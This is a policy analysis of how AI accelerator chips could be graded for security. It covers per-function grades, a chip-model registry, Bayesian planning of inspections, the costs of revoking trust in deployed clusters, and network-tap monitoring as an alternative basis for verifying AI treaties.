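The CHIPS Alliance's threat model for Caliptra includes side-channel and fault attacks but excludes attacks that require removing the lid of the chip's package. Resistance to lid-removal attacks is roughly what separates FIDO's L3+ from L3. A chip that used Caliptra as specified might therefore aim for L3, but its vendor would need to add protection and testing before claiming that it withstands attacks by a state laboratory.

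Reusing code can't replace testing the finished chip. Microsoft reports that Caliptra 2.1 has side-channel countermeasures for its new quantum-resistant algorithms, but how much a circuit leaks also depends on its physical layout. The CHIPS Alliance specification doesn't cover physical integration or security at the factory. Two vendors could use identical code and produce chips of different strength, so a laboratory would have to repeat the physical tests on each.

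A secure root of trust can also sign false information. The CHIPS Alliance lists manipulated measurements from the surrounding chip as a threat to Caliptra, but its threat table gives no countermeasure. A newer mode reduces this risk by giving Caliptra control of secure boot for the whole chip. But Caliptra doesn't work out where a chip is or count its computations. If another circuit supplies a false location, Caliptra's signature will make the false report look reliable.

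A shared component would also spread any flaw to every vendor that uses it, as Infineon's library did with EUCLEAK. Open code makes such a flaw easier for both outside researchers and attackers to find. One well-tested root of trust is still probably better than six private designs that few people have examined, if each chip's certificate names the component and its version.

### One grade or several

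A chip may protect its signing key well but measure its own use badly. Ansari's ratings suggest such differences will be common. Commercial attestation and software-based location tracking need more engineering but no fundamental research, while on-chip metering, which would count the chip's operations, has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them.

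The strength of metering would also depend on its design. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and memory accesses, but they are for debugging, and someone with access to the firmware can reach them. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner. In another design, thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip each block part of its work unless they receive a valid license. Ten thousand of them would occupy less than 1% of an H100, but Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per circuit leave enough room for defenses against side-channel and fault attacks. A third design uses a separate processor in a protected enclosure to monitor everything going into and out of the AI chip. This design is easier to harden, but a single break defeats it.

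One level for the whole chip would hide these differences. The table below shows grades for the functions of an invented chip. Grade 1 means that a function withstands attacks by companies, grade 2 that it also withstands attacks by non-state groups, and grade 3 that it withstands attacks by states or reveals their tampering. The last column gives the lowest grade among the function and everything it depends on.

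| Function | Grade when tested alone | Depends on | Usable grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key protection | 2 | No other function | 2 |
| Firmware integrity | 1 | Key protection | 1 |
| Location proof | 2 | Key protection | 2 |
| Usage metering | 2 | Key protection, firmware integrity | 1 |

The metering circuit meets grade 2, but firmware reads its counters and sends the totals for signing. An owner who can replace the firmware can report any number, so the signed totals can be trusted only at grade 1. The location proof avoids this problem if a fixed circuit, not firmware, answers the timing challenge.

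If the certificate showed only the lowest grade, this chip would get a 1, and an export regulator who cares only about location would reject it even though it is good enough for that purpose. If the certificate showed only the grade for key protection, a treaty body might trust usage reports that a well-funded non-state group could fake by altering the firmware. A separate grade for each function avoids both mistakes, but only if the laboratory also checks what each function depends on. Otherwise a vendor could advertise grade 2 metering that depends on a function with a lower grade.

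FIDO already grades one function separately by certifying fingerprint readers and other biometric components. Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* reports that a fingerprint component from Elan Microelectronics wrongly rejected 3.6% of genuine attempts, against a limit of 7%. A location proof could have a similar certificate with its own measure, such as the largest error in kilometers that an attacker managed to cause.

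The Caliptra specification sets the expected attacker separately for each thing it protects. The secret seed from which a chip derives its identity must withstand an expert attacker, while the listed attacks on the resulting private keys assume only a proficient one.

Separate grades make evaluation more expensive and comparison harder. With four functions and four possible results for each, including a fail, there are 256 combinations. A bank that sees thousands of ordinary customers a day benefits from FIDO's single level. A regulator or treaty body deals with far fewer chip models and can employ specialists, so the detail seems worth the extra expense and effort. Buyers could still get a single number if vendors had to use the lowest usable grade as the overall level. Similarly, under FIPS 140, a module's overall level is its lowest result in any area, and the certificate also lists the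 areas where it did better.

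## How a chip verifier could weigh vendors at different levels

No published proposal seems to grade competing vendors' AI chips the way FIDO grades login devices. The closest is *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design for AI agents, which are programs that act online on a person's behalf. It sorts evidence of how an agent's login keys are protected into four levels, from AL0 for keys in ordinary software to AL3 for keys in a protected environment that also isolates the agent's code. A website can then require a level without understanding each manufacturer's attestation format.

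AL3 covers environments from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Arm. The level depends on the type of protection, not on how well each company built it, so it is closer to FIDO's key protection types than to FIDO's certification levels. A verifier comparing AI chips would also need a record of what evaluators found about each chip model and a rule for turning that record into a decision.

### A registry entry for a chip model

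The registry could be a signed file like FIDO's metadata BLOB, with one entry for each chip model. The table shows a sample entry for an invented accelerator, the A1. Its grades use the earlier scale, on which grade 1 withstands tampering by companies, grade 2 also withstands tampering by non-state groups, and grade 3 either withstands tampering by states or reveals it.

| Field | Example | Use |
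|---|---|---|
| Vendor and model | Example Corp., A1 | Matching an attestation to its entry |
| Trust anchors | Two root certificates | Checking the chip's own certificate |
| Firmware | Hashes of versions 5 and 6 | Applying the grades only to code that a laboratory examined |
| Measured parts | Startup firmware and driver, but not network firmware | Knowing what a "success" result covers |
| Usable grades | Key protection 2, firmware integrity 1, location proof 2, usage metering 1 | Comparing the chip with the minimum for a particular use |
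| Tampering | Resists power measurements, only reveals opening of the package | Deciding whether someone has to inspect the chip |
| Evaluation | Laboratory, date, days of attack testing, and a score for each finding | Judging the evidence behind the grades |
| Outside certificates | FIPS 140-3 level 2, with number and expiry date | Meeting rules that name another scheme |
| Security components | Caliptra 2.1, and the company that laid out the circuit | Finding every model that contains a flawed part |
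| Status history | Dated reports, each marked as favorable or as a warning | Noticing suspensions and unfixed flaws |
| Affected chips | A range of serial numbers | Limiting a warning to part of the production |

The marking in the status history would stop old software from ignoring new kinds of warning, which it can do with FIDO's file. Unlike FIDO's file, the registry should also have separate statuses for "suspended", "no longer certified" and "do not trust".

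Reviewers already produce some of this information for data-center hardware. Open Compute Project's *The OCP Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) Program* covers GPUs, among other devices. According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, the reviewer's signed report is a CoRIM file that scores each finding, using the smart card industry's method for physical attacks.

*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes three scopes for these reviews. Scope 1 covers flaws in individual components, Scope 2 adds the interactions between components, and Scope 3 adds physical attacks. A registry could record the scope, but S.A.F.E. reviews have no pass or fail result, so a chip can complete Scope 3 with serious problems unresolved.

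The vendor also decides whether to publish the report. If a chip has no published report, its vendor may never have ordered a review or may have withheld an unfavorable one. A chip registry could prevent this ambiguity by requiring vendors to register each review before it starts, as medical journals require for clinical trials.

A registry of chip models doesn't show where individual chips are, and a smuggled chip may belong to a model with high security grades. Ansari discusses a separate registry that would track each chip from manufacture to destruction. Fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023, so registering chips where they are made looks practical. A verifier could look up a chip's serial number in that registry and its model's security grades in the registry of models.

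### Who should sign the registry

An industry body could probably start a registry soonest, since the Open Compute Project already works with chip vendors, cloud companies and review firms. But some participants, such as Google and Microsoft, make AI chips, so they would help run a registry that grades their own products and their competitors'. Including the outside reviewer's signed report in each entry would prevent the industry body from rewriting a review, although it could still leave out an unfavorable one.

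Unlike an industry body, a government can make evaluation a condition of export, punish vendors for false statements and draw on its own knowledge of attacks. But it may also want to favor domestic vendors, or to keep quiet about a flaw that its intelligence agencies exploit. An American export regulator could reasonably rely on a registry signed by the US government, but China would have little reason to accept that registry's grade for a Huawei chip.

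With several registries, each verifier could choose which to trust, much as organizations can use private sources of FIDO metadata. Vendors would then look for the most generous registry. A verifier could counter this by following two or more registries and using the lowest grade any of them gives. If one registry grades a chip's key protection at 3 and another at 2, the verifier would use 2.

This makes it hard for one corrupt registry to promote a weak chip, but easy for one hostile registry to discredit a good chip. A registry that lowers a grade should therefore have to publish evidence that another laboratory can check, though it could wait until the vendor has had time to fix the flaw. For a treaty between rivals, separate registries in a common format seem more realistic than a single signer, and the same laboratory report could appear in all of them.

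### Minimum grades

The simplest rule is to require a minimum grade. The Trusted Computing Group describes how a cloud operator's hardware policy may now depend on whether an approved vendor made the device and whether the device is in the expected data center. A minimum grade would let any vendor qualify by passing the same evaluation, without negotiating with every cloud operator. But a single minimum for every purpose would be too strict for some verifiers and too lenient for others.

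A better rule sets different minimums for different uses. Ganesan gives the example of a policy that requires AL2 and a person's approval before an AI agent can publish software. For AI chips, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets special requirements for accelerators in "weight enclaves", the areas that protect a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). These accelerators must prove their identity with keys anchored in hardware, support remote attestation and authenticate one another before exchanging data. Two chips could have all these features and still differ greatly in how well they resist attack, so grades would add useful information.

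The following table applies invented minimums to the A1.

| Verifier | Likely attacker | Minimum | Result for the A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer protecting its data | A dishonest cloud company | Key protection 1, firmware integrity 1 | Accepted |
| Export regulator checking a chip's country | A smuggling group | Location proof 2 | Accepted |
| Treaty body checking training runs | A state | Usage metering 3 | Refused |

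This rule uses separate grades well, but it treats every accepted chip alike. An export regulator would rely equally on a grade 2 and a grade 3 location proof.

### Using grades to plan inspections

A verifier could instead accept chips with different grades and inspect those with lower grades more often. To decide how much more often, it has to estimate how many cheating chips pass the remote check, which it can do with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

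The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 95% of chips comply with the rules. A compliant chip passes the remote check 99% of the time and otherwise fails because of an ordinary fault. A noncompliant chip passes 50% of the time if its vendor has weak security, but only 5% of the time if its vendor has strong security.

If *c* is the chance that a cheating chip passes, the share of passing chips that are cheating is:

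(0.05 × *c*) ÷ (0.05 × *c* + 0.95 × 0.99)

For the weak vendor, this is 0.025 ÷ 0.9655, or 2.59%. For the strong vendor, it is 0.0025 ÷ 0.943, or 0.27%. Among 10,000 passing chips from each vendor, the verifier would expect about 259 non-compliant chips from the weak vendor and 27 from the strong one. Without the remote check, it would expect 500 non-compliant chips in 10,000 from either vendor, so a pass reduces the risk by roughly half for the weak vendor and about 95% for the strong one.

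Suppose that inspectors can visit 1,000 of these 20,000 chips and always recognize a cheating one. If they divide their visits equally between the two vendors, they will find about 14 cheating chips on average. If they visit 900 of the weak vendor's chips and 100 of the strong vendor's, they will find about 24. Visiting only the weak vendor's chips would raise the total to 26, but owners of the strong vendor's chips would then know that they would not be inspected.

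A failed check doesn't prove cheating. With these numbers, about one in six failing chips from the strong vendor is compliant, as is more than one in four from the weak vendor. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a technical mismatch can come from deliberate evasion, a software error or a cosmic ray that flips a bit. An agreement could collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a violation, but cheats will pretend to have faults if inspectors always excuse them. The parties therefore need to agree in advance on how to investigate a failure.

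### Where the probabilities would come from

Grades only rank chips. A laboratory may have good reason to give one chip a 2 and another a 1, but those grades don't show that cheats will succeed 5% of the time with the first and 50% with the second. If the true rate for the stronger vendor is 20% rather than 5%, its 10,000 passing chips include 105 cheating ones instead of 27.

How the verifier divides inspections depends mainly on how often cheating chips from each vendor pass, so it doesn't need to know every number precisely. If 1% of chips are cheating instead of 5%, the two estimates fall to 51 and 5, but the weak vendor's chips are still about ten times as risky.

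A verifier could estimate this by hiring independent specialists, known as a *red team*, to try to forge attestations from each vendor's chips. If 20 teams try and all fail, the verifier can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 14%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 5% would take 59 failures in a row. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the teams are as capable as the real cheats, but a red team is unlikely to be as capable as a state.

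Such data are also scarce. Hardware security researchers told Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, that chip companies rarely hire leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Published reviews are a partial substitute. NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities in Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, and the developers addressed them before the report came out. A specialist can learn more from the details of those findings than from a grade, although the count can't be converted into a pass rate.

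The verifier can also replace its guesses with results from random inspections. By Cankaya's calculation, if inspectors check 100 randomly chosen chips and find no cheating, they can be 95% confident that at most 2.95% of chips are cheating. After 1,000 clean inspections, the limit falls to 0.30%. The required sample size barely depends on the total number of chips, so this works for a country with millions of them. In the example, about 115 clean inspections would suggest that the estimate for the weak vendor was too high. Testing the strong vendor's much lower estimate would take about 1,130 inspections.

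These figures assume that an inspection always detects cheating. That is reasonable for location, because an inspector can see whether the chip is in the building it reported. It is less reasonable for a stolen signing key, since some methods of extracting a key leave no mark on the chip.

### Why cheats would choose the weakest vendor

The example also assumed that cheating was equally common among both vendors' customers, but someone who plans to cheat has a reason to buy the chips that are easiest to fake. Suppose the two vendors sell equally many chips and every cheater buys from the weak vendor. Then 10% of the weak vendor's chips are cheating and none of the strong vendor's are. Among 10,000 passing chips from each vendor, the total number of cheating chips rises from 286 to 531, all from the weak vendor.

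Not every cheat can easily switch vendors. A company may have software that runs on only one brand, or may already own the chips it wants to misuse. A state planning years ahead has more choice, especially if it can direct a domestic vendor.

Extra inspections make the weak vendor less attractive to cheaters, but only at great expense. A cheating chip has a 5% chance of escaping the remote check if it comes from the strong vendor and a 50% chance if it comes from the weak one. To reduce the weak vendor's overall escape rate to 5%, inspectors would have to visit 90% of its chips that pass the remote check, since 50% × 10% = 5%.

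Setting a minimum level for all vendors would be much cheaper. If it reduced a cheating chip's chance of passing from 50% to 20% at the weakest accepted vendor, the number of cheating chips would fall from 531 to about 220, even if every cheater still chose that vendor. The verifier could then use inspections to handle the remaining differences between vendors.

The Open Compute Project's S.O.L.I.D. requirements, released in January 2026, come close to such a minimum and cover GPUs and other accelerators. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, which promotes a company's review service, explains that a device's root of trust must have protections against side-channel and fault attacks. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewer documents whether it is secure anyway. This flexibility helps designers, but a treaty body would probably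 want firmer limits on exceptions.

Vendors with little security experience could reach the minimum by adopting a shared design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends an open-source security processor, possibly based on Caliptra or a similar project called OpenTitan. A vendor could build it into an accelerator or add it as a separate chip.

### Chips outside the scheme

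Some vendors will refuse to have their chips evaluated, perhaps to protect trade secrets or because they expect a bad result. Kondziela and colleagues note that a S.A.F.E. reviewer can withhold the short report if the vendor supplies too little information. The verifier has no reason to rely on attestations from a chip whose vendor refuses evaluation, though it shouldn't treat the refusal as proof of cheating. In the invented example, the verifier would expect 500 cheating chips in 10,000 and plan its inspections accordingly, which would give the vendor's customers a reason to ask for an evaluation.

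Vendors in rival states are a harder case. Neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other's laboratories the full design of its best chips. Either country could buy the other's chips and attack them without the design documents. This could prove that a chip was weak, but a failed attack would be poor evidence that it was strong.

Pressure to accept foreign evaluation may also backfire. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's chip industry, and intrusive evaluation requirements could have a similar effect. As more countries learn to make advanced chips, the countries that dominate production today will have less power to impose such requirements. A treaty should therefore include a way to monitor chips that none of its members' registries can grade.

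Many older chips can't produce a suitable attestation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests checking whether a firmware update could add security functions to processors already inside some accelerators. For chips where that doesn't work, Baker and colleagues propose attaching monitoring devices and verifying the locations and owners of random samples. Inspectors might exempt small quantities of chips. They would also have to reconstruct the history of chips that have already changed hands, which may be impossible for some.

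### The cost of rejecting a cluster

If a company stops trusting a €50 security key, replacing it for 1,000 employees costs €50,000. Replacing a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost about $300 million, not counting the work its owner would lose. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million of these chips would cost $120 billion. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but flaws in the hardware itself usually last as long as the chip.

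A verifier would therefore hesitate to reject a chip model already in use, even after learning of a serious flaw, especially if governments depended on the same chips. Vendors can foresee this, so the threat of revocation gives them less reason to invest in security. Banking regulators have a similar problem with banks that are too large to close.

Smaller penalties are more believable, so they can deter more than larger ones. If everyone expects only a 5% chance that a regulator would reject a $300 million cluster, the owner's expected loss is $15 million. If a flaw instead automatically triggers outside monitoring that costs 10% of the hardware's price, the owner faces a certain cost of $30 million. This is about as much as owners might tolerate, since Cankaya expects acceptance of monitoring to depend on keeping its cost below 10%, and ideally below 1%. At 1%, monitoring would cost only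 $3 million and deter less.

The registry could also lower only the grade affected by the flaw. If researchers found a way to falsify the A1's usage reports, an export regulator could still rely on the chip's location proof. The vendor could lose permission to sell more A1s for treaty-monitored data centers until it fixed the problem. It should pay for much of the extra inspection, because the chips' owners didn't create the flaw.

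Some flaws require a faster response. If someone publishes a key that can forge attestations for every A1, verifiers have to stop accepting those attestations at once. But owners don't necessarily have to turn off their chips, and could keep using them under outside monitoring, as with older hardware. Separating these two decisions would make it easier for a registry to issue an urgent warning, because it wouldn't immediately shut down billions of dollars' worth of equipment.

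### Verification without trusted AI chips

Some researchers would avoid relying on AI chips' attestations in the first place. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, advises the field to give low priority to accelerators that two rival states could both trust. The proposed alternative monitors the data passing in and out of a group of AI servers:

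1. Simple devices called *network taps* copy the traffic. They send only hashes of it to the verifier, while the data center's owner keeps the data.
2. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The owner must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data center.
3. At least three computer systems check the data and repeat the AI computation. The owner trusts one system, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
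4. The systems compare their results. They release a short verdict only if they agree, and a disagreement leads to an investigation.

If the owner used the servers for a secret training run, the repeated computation shouldn't match the recorded traffic. Guards, cameras and sensors would make it harder to bypass the taps. The parts that both sides must trust are simple optical components, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibers, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

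A grade from a competent laboratory would not be enough to settle a dispute between two nuclear powers, because the case against trusting a rival's chips is strong. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a backdoor by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any circuits, and even inspection with an electron microscope may not reveal it. Certified chips have also had more ordinary flaws. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel Trusted Platform Module despite its high security certification.

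Another practical advantage of network taps is that inspectors can add them to existing data centers. Cankaya aims for installation within weeks or months, while new chips would take years. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-center computations today, but that about five years of serious effort could make this possible.

The design is still a working draft, and several parts need engineering and testing. The audit computers must reproduce AI computations exactly, even though small differences in the order of arithmetic can change the results. Baker and colleagues warn that the most thorough taps would require companies to redesign hardware next to the AI chips. Outside measurements may miss a small amount of undeclared use. The approach depends on access to the building, so it can't monitor smuggled chips or a secret data center.

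Outside monitoring seems a better foundation than chip grades for a treaty between hostile states. Grades could still help inspectors decide where to take more samples, since a data center whose chips have weak security offers more ways to cheat. They would also matter to cloud customers and export regulators, who usually can't install monitoring taps in someone else's building.

A registry would also help the parties choose the audit computers. These computers differ from one another so that an attacker has to defeat several systems at once. Before installation, the parties could use the registry's list of components to check that the systems don't share a security component. The registry's grades would help a third country without its own chip laboratories choose a system it could trust.
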